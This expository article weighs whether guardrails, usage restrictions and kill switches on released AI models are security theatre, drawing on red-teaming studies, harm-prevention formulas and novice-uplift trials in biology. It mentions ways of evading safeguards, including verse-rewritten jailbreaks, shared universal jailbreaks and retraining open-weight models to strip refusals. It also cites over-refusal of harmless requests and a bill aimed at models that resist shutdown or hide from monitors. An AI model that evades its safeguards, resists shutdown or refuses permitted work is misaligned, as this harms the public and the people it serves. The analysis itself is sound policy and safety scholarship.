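# Guardrails and kill switches on released AI models: the criticism that they are security theatre

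## The measures and the charge of security theatre

Companies that release AI models to the public, and the governments that oversee them, have three main ways to limit what a malicious user can do with a model. Guardrails are technical measures that make the model refuse certain requests, or make the system around it block certain requests or outputs. Usage restrictions are rules on who may use a model and for what. A kill switch is the technical ability or legal power to throttle, suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Critics call these measures security theatre, meaning that they make people feel safer while doing little to make them safer. Defenders reply that an imperfect barrier still makes misuse harder and prevents some harm. The argument is mostly about serious misuse, that is, the deliberate use of a model towards mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or harm on a similar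 scale.

### Hosted and open-weight models

The AI models discussed here are neural networks. Each is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. A developer's options for dealing with misuse depend on who holds the weights.

The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights secret and runs the model on servers that it or its partners control. Users send requests to these servers through a chat window or a programming interface, so the developer can check each request, add a filter, close an account or switch the service off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and alter them with further training. The developer cannot then change those copies or switch them off. Both kinds of model count as released because the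 public can use them.

In July 2026, the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla reported in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that all of the most capable models were hosted. He wrote that the best open-weight models, among them the Chinese DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, had historically trailed by six months to a year, though some measurements put recent versions of GLM and Kimi close to the hosted leaders on some tasks. Training a model from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, but retraining a finished one for a new purpose is relatively cheap, so a malicious user who wants an unrestricted model can retrain an existing one instead of building one.

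### What each measure does

A developer can build a guardrail into a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, or put one around it by adding a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. In the usual training procedure, as described in *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025), people rank alternative answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its scores then steer further training of the first. Both kinds of guardrail can fail because people can phrase a request in endless ways and a model may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. A prompt that gets past the guardrails is called a jailbreak, which is universal if it elicits a whole class of harmful behaviour and narrow if it elicits only one. A harmless request that a guardrail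 blocks is called a false positive. Developers devised guardrails for their own products, and the law has begun to encourage their use. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks continuously. On an open-weight model, a classifier runs only if the user chooses to run it, and further training can remove the refusals.

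Developers impose usage restrictions on people by setting terms of use, checking identities, and banning accounts that break the rules. Some also offer trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer guardrails. Developers often introduce restrictions and guardrails together. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, OpenAI changed the system so that the attack would work less often and amended its terms of use to forbid the attempt. Developers proposed most such rules themselves, but members of Congress would now go further and require the largest developers to be able to suspend any account that threatens to break the law or the terms of service.

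A kill switch acts on the model as a whole. For a hosted model, it can be as simple as a command that stops the servers from responding. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed requiring kill switches and letting the Department of Homeland Security order their use (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed a similar requirement nearly two years earlier, told an expert panel to consider one, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory switches the same month. People use the term loosely. USA TODAY's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* applies it to any guardrail that could stop an AI agent (a model that takes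 actions with software tools) from doing something unwanted. In 2024, PYMNTS's *AI Firms Agree to ‘Kill Switch’ Policy, Raising Concerns and Questions* used it for a pledge companies had made in Seoul to halt development of a model if it crossed certain risk thresholds. That pledge doesn't give anyone a way to stop a model already in use.

### Schneier's definition

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, says in *Why Vaccine Cards Are So Easily Forged* (2022) that he coined the phrase "security theatre" in 2003. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include the National Guard troops who were stationed in US airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

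Two years earlier, in *In Praise of Security Theater*, Schneier (2007) had described theatre as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". A critic who adopts that wording has to show what the designers intended, whereas the 2009 wording concerns only results. Most critics of AI measures need only the 2009 version, and they usually soften it, saying that a measure does little where Schneier wrote that it does nothing.

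The 2007 essay also partly defends security theatre. Schneier had visited a hospital that tagged infants with electronic bracelets, which set off an alarm if anyone carried a child through the ward's doors. Abductions were so rare (about 233 in the United States in 22 years, or one birth in 375,000) that he thought the bracelets could hardly be there to prevent them. He thought they were worth having because they calmed mothers whose babies the staff kept taking away for tests. He defended the troops with empty guns for the same reason, because a jittery public needed to hear that it was all right to fly.

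Reassurance has value, he argued, only when people feel less safe than they are, because it makes their sense of safety more accurate. It does harm once they feel safer than they are. He still considered most security theatre a bad trade-off, and thought politicians and companies used it to avoid the hard work of real protection. His concession can excuse an ineffective AI guardrail only if the public overestimates the danger of serious misuse, and few people who campaign for guardrails believe it does.

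### Three things that are not theatre

Imperfect security lets some attackers through but still reduces harm. Schneier's example is the paper card that recorded a Covid vaccination. Anyone could forge one, but he thought the cards were useful because most people complied and a few cheats did not endanger public health. By the end of the essay he was calling the card checks in New York restaurants "that security theater", so even the concept's inventor does not draw a sharp line. He made an exception for catastrophic attacks such as the launch of nuclear missiles, where security ought to stop every bad actor even if it becomes a nuisance to everyone else. Serious misuse of AI is more like a missile launch than a forged vaccine card. A barrier that stops only some catastrophic attackers is inadequate, but that is a different criticism from calling it theatre.

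A security measure may work well against one threat and do nothing about the one a critic has in mind. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the emergency power would apply when a model interferes with its own shutdown, conceals what it is doing from a monitoring system, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. These are mostly cases of a machine out of control. A terrorist who quietly gets advice from a compliant model might not trigger the power until people had died. This objection is fair because the bill's backers have not offered it only as a defence against runaway systems. In Lieu's press release, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, endorses the bill and cites the help that models may soon give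 with chemical and biological weapons.

Security theatre does not require deliberate deception, in which someone who knows that a measure fails tells others that it works. In 2025 Schneier and John Kelsey wrote about "rational astrologies", practices that people treat as effective for social or institutional reasons with little evidence that they are. An organisation may have to show regulators, customers or a jury that it did all it could, even when it could do little. Everyone involved may be sincere, so proof that a developer's guardrail fails does not show that the developer lied.

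A cheap door lock illustrates the differences between imperfect security, security theatre and deception. A burglar with a crowbar can get past the lock in a minute, but it stops a passer-by who tries door handles, and most householders know roughly how little it would withstand, so it is imperfect security. It does not stop a lodger who has a key, but nobody fits it for that purpose. The same lock becomes theatre if a jeweller puts it on a strongroom and feels safe because of it. A locksmith who swore that it would resist a crowbar, knowing that it would not, has also deceived the jeweller.

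The age prompt on a website is a harder case. The visitor clicks a button to declare that they are over 18, and the site checks nothing. The prompt is useless against a curious twelve-year-old, and if it reassures some parent or legislator, it is very close to pure theatre. Yet it may turn back a visitor who arrived by mistake, and it may protect the operator in court, which Schneier expressly counted as real security against a legal threat. An operator who tells parents that the button keeps children out, knowing that it does not, deceives them.

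Whether the lock or the prompt is security theatre depends on which attacker one has in mind and on what the people it is meant to protect believe about it. A critic of an AI guardrail should specify both.

### How the phrase reached AI

An early academic use of the charge of security theatre concerned tests, and only indirectly guardrails. Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, mentioned it eight times. Feffer and four co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University asked what the word covered in practice. They examined six red-teaming exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a range of models at the DEF CON hacker conference. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the public comments that the National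 Institute of Standards and Technology had collected on the subject.

Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what a tester should report. Volunteers and paid crowd workers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pursue harmful output that was easy to produce, so harder risks might go untested. Organisers published specific examples of failures for only half of the exercises. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that the researchers thought nobody would accept, such as leaking private information. Feffer and colleagues concluded that gestures towards red-teaming as a cure for every risk "verge on security theater". They also considered the tests necessary, if perhaps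 insufficient, and noted that every exercise had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

The models in the study have long been superseded, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not see everything that companies did in private. Red teaming is also a way of testing guardrails and does not itself block any user. The study therefore gives reason to discount a developer's assurance that it has tested its guardrails, but leaves open how well they work. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) took up the complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warning that without a process for turning findings into fixes, the exercise becomes "performative".

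The charge spread from tests to guardrails themselves. When OpenAI published classifiers for other companies to use, the journalist Beatrice Nolan warned in *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (2025) that they might give users a false sense of security. She did not use the phrase "security theatre", but Ismail Pelaseyed did in January 2026, writing in *AI Guardrails Are Useless* (2026) that "most AI guardrails on the market today are security theater". Pelaseyed runs the technical side of a firm with a commercial interest in the matter, and he was criticising the generic products that businesses buy to constrain their own AI agents. His complaint has little to do with people asking a public chatbot how to build a bomb.

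Schneier most recently used the term in August 2026, when he worried that clothes that supposedly confuse facial recognition were mostly theatre because nobody had tested them seriously. A similar criticism could be made of guardrails against terrorism. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reported in July 2026 that there appeared to be no plans to measure systematically how leading models respond to a user who asks for help with an attack. The centre argues that such measurement should begin because it expects that every leading model will eventually be able to give terrorists useful information unless guardrails prevent it.

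### The charge as an argument

Critics seldom set out the whole of their reasoning. With the missing steps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Serious misusers are capable and motivated.
2. They can evade the measure.
3. If the measure does block them, they can get similar help elsewhere.
4. So the measure prevents little serious misuse.
5. Its makers or sponsors nevertheless present it as protection, and it has a cost.

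A measure of which all this is true is security theatre.

A blocked user can get the same result through evasion or through substitution, which means switching to another model or method that gives similar help. A critic needs to show only that one of them works. Rescorla points to both, citing jailbreaks as simple as rewriting a request in verse and uncensored versions of popular open-weight models that already circulate widely. The case for substitution depends largely on how the models compare in uplift, meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of success over what they could do without it. If the next-best model offers nearly the same uplift, blocking the best one does little to hinder an attacker. Rescorla accepts that it hinders them somewhat, since attackers who fall back on open-weight models must find their own computing power and accept slightly worse results.

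Schneier, who coined the phrase "security theatre", offers little support for the premise that misusers are capable. In 2018 he divided terrorists into amateurs, whom even basic security deters or catches, and professionals, who will get round the most stringent security. He also thought terrorism was rare mainly because attacks are hard to carry out and easy to bungle. If most people who would misuse a model are amateurs, the premise applies to only a minority of them. Critics can answer that this minority does the worst damage, which may be right but needs evidence of its own. Schneier firmly agrees with the critics about substitution, arguing that money a government spends on guarding railways is wasted if the bombers go to a shopping mall.

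The argument is weakest where it moves from what misusers can do to the conclusion that a measure "prevents little" harm. Someone who could find a jailbreak may give up first, or be noticed while trying.

To call a useless measure theatre, a critic must also show that the developer overstated the protection it gives. If the developer said only that a classifier would slow down novices, evidence that experts beat it doesn't refute that claim. The drawbacks of guardrails are easier to show. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which guardrails led a model to refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. A summary of Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes a more serious kind of false positive, in which hosted models refuse to help security staff analyse malicious software while attackers run models that don't refuse.

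The argument also depends on the measure. A banned user can evade a usage restriction by opening another account under another name. Users of a hosted model cannot evade a kill switch this way, because it stops the service for everyone, so the criticism rests only on substitution, the use of another model instead. The British government used this argument when it rejected a kill-switch amendment proposed by Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar, it said that blocking access to models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, made the equivalent point about runaway agents, telling USA TODAY that the software controlling them could switch from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's, and then to a Chinese one.

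### Who makes the charge

Security engineers supply most of the premises behind the charge, but only some, such as Schneier and Pelaseyed, use the phrase "security theatre". Rescorla makes the core of the argument in other terms, holding that it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users and that policy should concentrate on the downstream effects. He also rates guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective", so he accepts the premises about well-funded attackers but not the conclusion that the measures are theatre. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, criticises how AI companies present the issue. Asked whether their talk of danger was partly public relations, he said a lot of it was, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). He also has no faith in outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

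Academic critics are split in the same way. Feffer and colleagues use the phrase but soften it with "verge on". Spelda and Stritecky use the term "securitization", meaning routines that manage public unease about a risk and make claims of safety acceptable. They argue that no finite set of tests can guarantee how a model will behave on all future requests, and that companies promise more than their tools can deliver. They also cite evidence that classifiers make jailbreaking harder. They object to the guarantee, so much of their criticism would not apply to a developer that promised less.

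Opponents of regulation have concentrated on kill switches, but press reports of their objections do not show them using the phrase "security theatre". Some Republican senators oppose the bills, and on 16 September 2026 the Senate blocked an attempt to rush one through, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The Next Web reported that critics of the Lieu and Moran bill fear an administration hostile to a particular AI company could use the shutdown power as a political weapon. This objection fits poorly with the charge of theatre because it assumes the switch would work.

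Some safety advocates share the doubts about current assurances but draw the opposite conclusion, that stronger measures are needed. They too mostly do not use the phrase "security theatre". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill, arguing that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, called the bill a great step and said that the risk of human extinction needed more work.

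## How a safeguard that can be evaded may still reduce harm

Defenders of guardrails can concede that determined attackers get past them. Their main reply is that other attackers fail or give up, and that critics have to estimate how much harm those people would have done before concluding that guardrails prevent little.

### A formula for harm prevented

A simple formula expresses the reply. One applies it to each group of misusers separately and adds up the results:

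harm prevented = attempts × uplift × harm per success × share blocked × (1 − share who substitute)

Attempts are the number of times a year that members of the group try to use the model to cause harm. Uplift is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success. If an attempt would succeed 5% of the time without the model and 15% of the time with it, the uplift is 0.10. Harm per success is the average damage a successful attempt causes, measured in the same unit for every group, such as deaths or dollars. Multiplying these three gives the harm that the model would add if it had no safeguards.

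The share blocked is the fraction of attempts in which the user gets no useful help from the model. It includes attempts that a filter stops and attempts that users abandon even though they could have got past it. Blocking someone who then gets the help elsewhere prevents no harm, so the last term excludes such people.

The following example uses invented numbers.

| Group | Attempts | Uplift | Harm per success | Blocked | Substitute | Harm added without the measure | Harm prevented |
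|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 10,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 90% | 30% | 1,000 | 630 |
| Skilled criminals | 500 | 0.05 | 100 | 40% | 80% | 2,500 | 200 |
| Well-resourced groups | 5 | 0.02 | 100,000 | 10% | 90% | 10,000 | 100 |

The measure prevents 930 of 13,500 units, or about 7%. It also blocks roughly 88% of attempts, because nearly all of them are casual. A developer could truthfully publish the 88% figure even if a critic were right to call the measure almost useless.

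Now suppose that the measure blocks 50% of attempts by well-resourced groups, and that only 20% of those blocked find a substitute. It then prevents 4,000 units in that group and 4,830 overall, about 36%. The whole difference comes from five attempts a year, since nothing has changed for the other 10,500. At an uplift of 0.02, those five produce one additional success per decade, which is too few for anyone to tell from attack counts which pair of percentages is right.

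Critics and defenders can accept the same formula and still reach opposite conclusions. Rescorla, who thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated misusers, would presumably assume a low blocked share for the last group. A defender might assume a high share, because a well-funded group can still lack people with the skill or patience to beat a good filter. They disagree about facts, some of which are very hard to observe.

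The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers have begun to explore such estimates. They compare the risk with safeguards to the risk without them, and may ask experts what resources potential adversaries have and how long those adversaries would spend on evasion. They can then vary each estimate to see which ones affect the result most. In the invented example, those would be the estimates for the well-resourced groups.

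For simplicity, the formula treats a substitute as either just as good as the blocked model or useless. If the skilled criminals switched to a model that gave half the uplift, the measure would prevent 600 units in that group instead of 200. Finding a substitute also takes time, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats that time as a random wait. Under the paper's baseline assumptions, a sophisticated adversary who cannot use a model waits just over a year on average for an adequate replacement, so about 61% have one within a year and 85% within two. The share who substitute therefore depends on the period considered, and a guardrail may delay an attack that it cannot prevent.

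Commey also considers safeguards that users can remove, such as those on an open-weight model. The baseline assumes that sophisticated users remove them, but that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. On those assumptions, a developer does better to publish the model with safeguards than without, unless opportunistic misuse is so rare that the safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users.

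All of these inputs are illustrative, and the preprint is most useful for showing how much the results depend on them. Commey compared four ways of releasing a model, from hosted or gated access to open weights with minimal restrictions, across 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Each of the four was best in some combinations. Hosted or gated access was best in 18%, but that figure fell to 8% when Commey narrowed the ranges of the inputs and rose to 32% when he widened them.

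### Deterrence by cost

Someone who could evade a guardrail may decide that it is not worth the trouble. An attacker's expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success to them. To get past a safeguard, they may have to spend time finding a jailbreak and money on new accounts or better hardware, and a string of suspicious requests may lead to a ban or a report to the police. The attacker gives up when this added time, money and risk outweigh the gain they expected after allowing for the attack's other expenses, effort and risks. A safeguard can therefore deter a person for whom the attack was barely worthwhile without affecting one who stands to gain a great deal.

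A safeguard can add no more to an attacker's costs than switching to the cheapest alternative would. Suppose an extortionist expects to make a $5,000 profit from an attack with a model's help. A filter that takes $6,000 worth of effort to beat will deter him if he has no other option, but not if an unrestricted model will do the same job for an extra $500.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a method for estimating risk in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their formula resembles the one above. Annual risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage per success and the average chance of success. That chance depends on how long an attacker keeps trying, so experts have to estimate how it rises with the time spent and how much time attackers are willing to spend.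 The developer pays testers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests despite the safeguards, records how long they take, and adds that time to what an attack would otherwise need. Subtracting the risk that would exist without an AI assistant gives the risk that the safeguarded model adds.

In another invented case, a novice needs 100 answers from a model and can use five a day. With an unrestricted model, he has them all in 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, he needs 60, and a novice who would quit between day 20 and day 60 never gets all the answers. The safeguards have then prevented some harm, even though all 100 requests would eventually have succeeded.

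*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats deterrence as a game in which a defender first decides how much to invest in protection and an attacker then decides how much effort to make. The simulations varied the attacker's cost of effort from 0.125 to 8 in the model's own units. At 0.6, a defender who invested could deter the attack altogether. From 4 upwards, the existing protection was enough and the defender bought nothing more. Letting the defender pay for faster repairs, as well as for finding flaws, did not change the 0.6 threshold but made deterrence cheaper. The simulated attacker weighs costs precisely, but real attackers may not.

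Safeguards that deter misuse by adding expense and work fail against people who are motivated enough to accept both. Clymer and colleagues analyze only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A state or a well-funded terrorist group can take on months of extra work. The method offers the least guidance about the kind of group that accounts for most of the harm in the table.

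It also fails when one person finds a bypass and shares it. A universal jailbreak may take months to find but only a few minutes for others to use. Clymer and colleagues simulated one appearing suddenly. Risk rose quickly, but with their example settings it took three months to cross the developer's limit, because attacks took a long time to carry out. A developer who repaired the fault or restricted access within one month would have stayed below the limit. Their hypothetical developer patches known jailbreaks every 24 hours, rewards people who report them, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

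That defence depends on having time to react. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Patching works only on hosted models.

### Whether blocked offenders move elsewhere

Criminologists refer to substitution as displacement. They have studied it for more than thirty years because critics of locks, lighting and cameras say that these merely move crime to the next street. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested this claim by reviewing evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder to commit by changing the settings where they happen.

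According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, Guerette and Bowers began with more than 200 evaluations of crime-prevention measures and found 102 that examined whether crime shifted elsewhere (displacement) or also fell where the measure did not apply (diffusion of benefit). Two reviewers independently coded the 574 observations in these studies for signs of either effect. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefit in 27%. In the 13 studies that allowed a closer comparison, the measures tended to prevent more crime than they displaced.

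The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. Many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support firm conclusions, and a few reported displacement without giving the data. The 26% figure also cannot serve as the share who substitute in the formula, because it is the share of observations in which researchers saw signs of displacement, not the share of blocked people who went elsewhere and succeeded.

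In a second review, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), Bowers, Johnson and colleagues similarly concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that diffusion of benefit was more likely.

There are counterexamples. CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures* describes a case in which vehicle theft, robbery, bicycle theft and theft from the person all increased after burglary security devices were introduced. New security measures at the port of Rotterdam drew port employees into cocaine trafficking, where they supplied information or access cards or got round the security checks themselves. Trusted access to AI models carries a similar risk, because a group that cannot beat a filter may recruit someone the developer has exempted from it.

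The research is evidence against the assumption that almost every blocked misuser will go elsewhere. It is less help to a defender who wants to estimate how many AI users would switch, because the reviews cover physical crime, and software differs from burglary in ways that mostly make switching easier. A burglar who finds one street well protected has to travel to another, learn its layout and risk being noticed there, while a blocked user can open a different model in another browser tab. A universal jailbreak also works for everyone who reads it, whereas a burglar who picks one lock still has to pick the next. Motivation probably differs too, since someone planning a mass-casualty attack has already committed to a long project and has more reason than a passing thief to look for another way in.

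A few of the differences help the defender. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once, which no lock manufacturer can do. An impulsive user may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model instead. Diffusion of benefit might also have an equivalent if people banned from one service assumed that other services were watching them too, though this is speculation.

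### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The availability of substitutes also affects how much danger a model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the additional risk they create compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. For example, an open-weight model that gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic adds little risk if the same information is on the internet. By the same reasoning, guardrails on a model with a low marginal risk can prevent little harm.

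Their framework has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of this harm already occurs, identifies existing defences, looks for evidence of what the model adds, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The existing level of harm is difficult to establish. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends estimating it from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement before adding AI to the calculation.

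Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, on harms ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and judged six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that those studies could not by themselves show that open-weight models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. In two preliminary analyses of their own, they rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. The vulnerability rating dates from February 2024 and concerns far weaker models than those now available. The general criticism is less dated, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

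Later critics have mostly objected to the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts comparing a new model with the technology of, say, 2023 and comparing it with the most dangerous models already available. The second comparison can hide a steady increase in risk. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous one, each looks almost harmless, but together they add ten points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects using every model on the market as the baseline, because poorly safeguarded ones are already widespread. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, so risk across the industry could grow undetected.

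*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports using marginal risk in most cases but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that if developers count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

By October 2025 several companies had written a version of that comparison into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Under such a policy, a company might weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI said it would do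 so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and that it would remain more protective than the rival.

Williams and colleagues find the reasoning intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it reliably, because they cannot easily measure a rival's model or see all of its safeguards. Someone with harmful aims might also combine two models with different strengths and do more harm than either would allow alone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

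A post on the forum LessWrong, *Marginal Risk is BS*, dismisses the whole idea as an excuse to go on building dangerous systems. The comments describe three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each can truthfully say it adds about three percentage points.

The same difficulty affects the share of blocked users who switch to an alternative. A company that installs a filter on its own may see most of the skilled criminals it blocks move to its rivals, and conclude that the filter is futile. If all comparable services adopted the filter, and the share who switch fell from 80% to 20%, the filter would prevent 800 of that group's 2,500 units instead of 200. Open-weight models already in circulation limit how far that share could fall.

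## What released models add to serious misuse

A guardrail can prevent only the harm that the model would otherwise add. Critics can therefore argue that guardrails have little to prevent if models give attackers little help, and are too weak if models give them a great deal, because determined people can evade them. Whether this argument works depends on how much released models help attackers, which varies with the user and the task.

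### What different misusers lack

Someone with no scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, manual skill, materials, equipment and the patience to continue after repeated failures. A model can supply much of the knowledge and help diagnose the failures, but the novice still has to do the work by hand. Biologists call skill that comes only with practice tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how well novices' lack of it protects the public. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that this lack is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

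A skilled criminal has some money and technical ability in one field, but is short of time, staff and expertise outside that field. A gang that knows how to extort companies may be unable to find new flaws in their software, and a model might find them for the gang. All of this work happens on computers, so it requires no manual skill, and a model with software tools can do some of the steps itself.

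A state-backed group has laboratories, money and trained people, but it may lack the few specialists who know how to solve a particular problem, and it may want to work faster. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. Anthropic adds that sophisticated users know how to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research.

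### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They assigned 76 to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Participants received only broad objectives and had to work out the methods and materials for themselves. The staff who assessed their results did not know who had used a model.

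The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. At growing cells, 68.8% of the model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this gap fell just short of statistical significance. The model users also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

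Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely as one without to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

For the core sequence alone, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the 6.6% success rate without a model by that ratio gives a success rate with a model of about 8.7%, with a range from 4.6% to 15.5%. Uplift in the formula for harm prevented would then be about 0.02, but it could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.09.

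The trial was too small to estimate precisely how much the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Critics therefore cannot cite the trial as proof that the models of 2025 gave novices no help.

The lab study is even weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of manual skill was not the only thing that held people back. The analysis, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, contrasts a mid-2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones.

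Better advice may not help more novices finish, and only another trial could measure how many would. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do, or of what models could do when connected to tools that automate laboratory work. However, they supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and do all the work in it.

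### Novices at a computer

Models help novices much more with problems that can be solved entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems relevant to misuse. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding or design task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models again dated from around mid-2025.

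Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical problem-solving in virology, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1% and experts without them 22.2%. The comparison with experts favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had at most 30.

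The advantage disappeared on a long virology task for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because a model would have helped most with finding the right literature, and supplying the paper made that step unnecessary.

Of the participants who used models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues inferred that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. The percentage is less informative than it looks because the questionnaire did not ask directly about refusals. Participants wrote free-text comments after each task, language models labelled the comments, and anyone who did not mention trouble with safeguards counted towards the 89.6%.

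The labelling also looks unreliable. It recorded a model's refusal for 25% of participants who had access to models and 22% of those who did not. The researchers also gave the long virology task to four models working alone, and two of them refused most or all of the prompts. Participants had several models to choose from, so if one refused, they could ask another. The study is better evidence that people could easily switch between hosted models in 2025 than that guardrails never worked.

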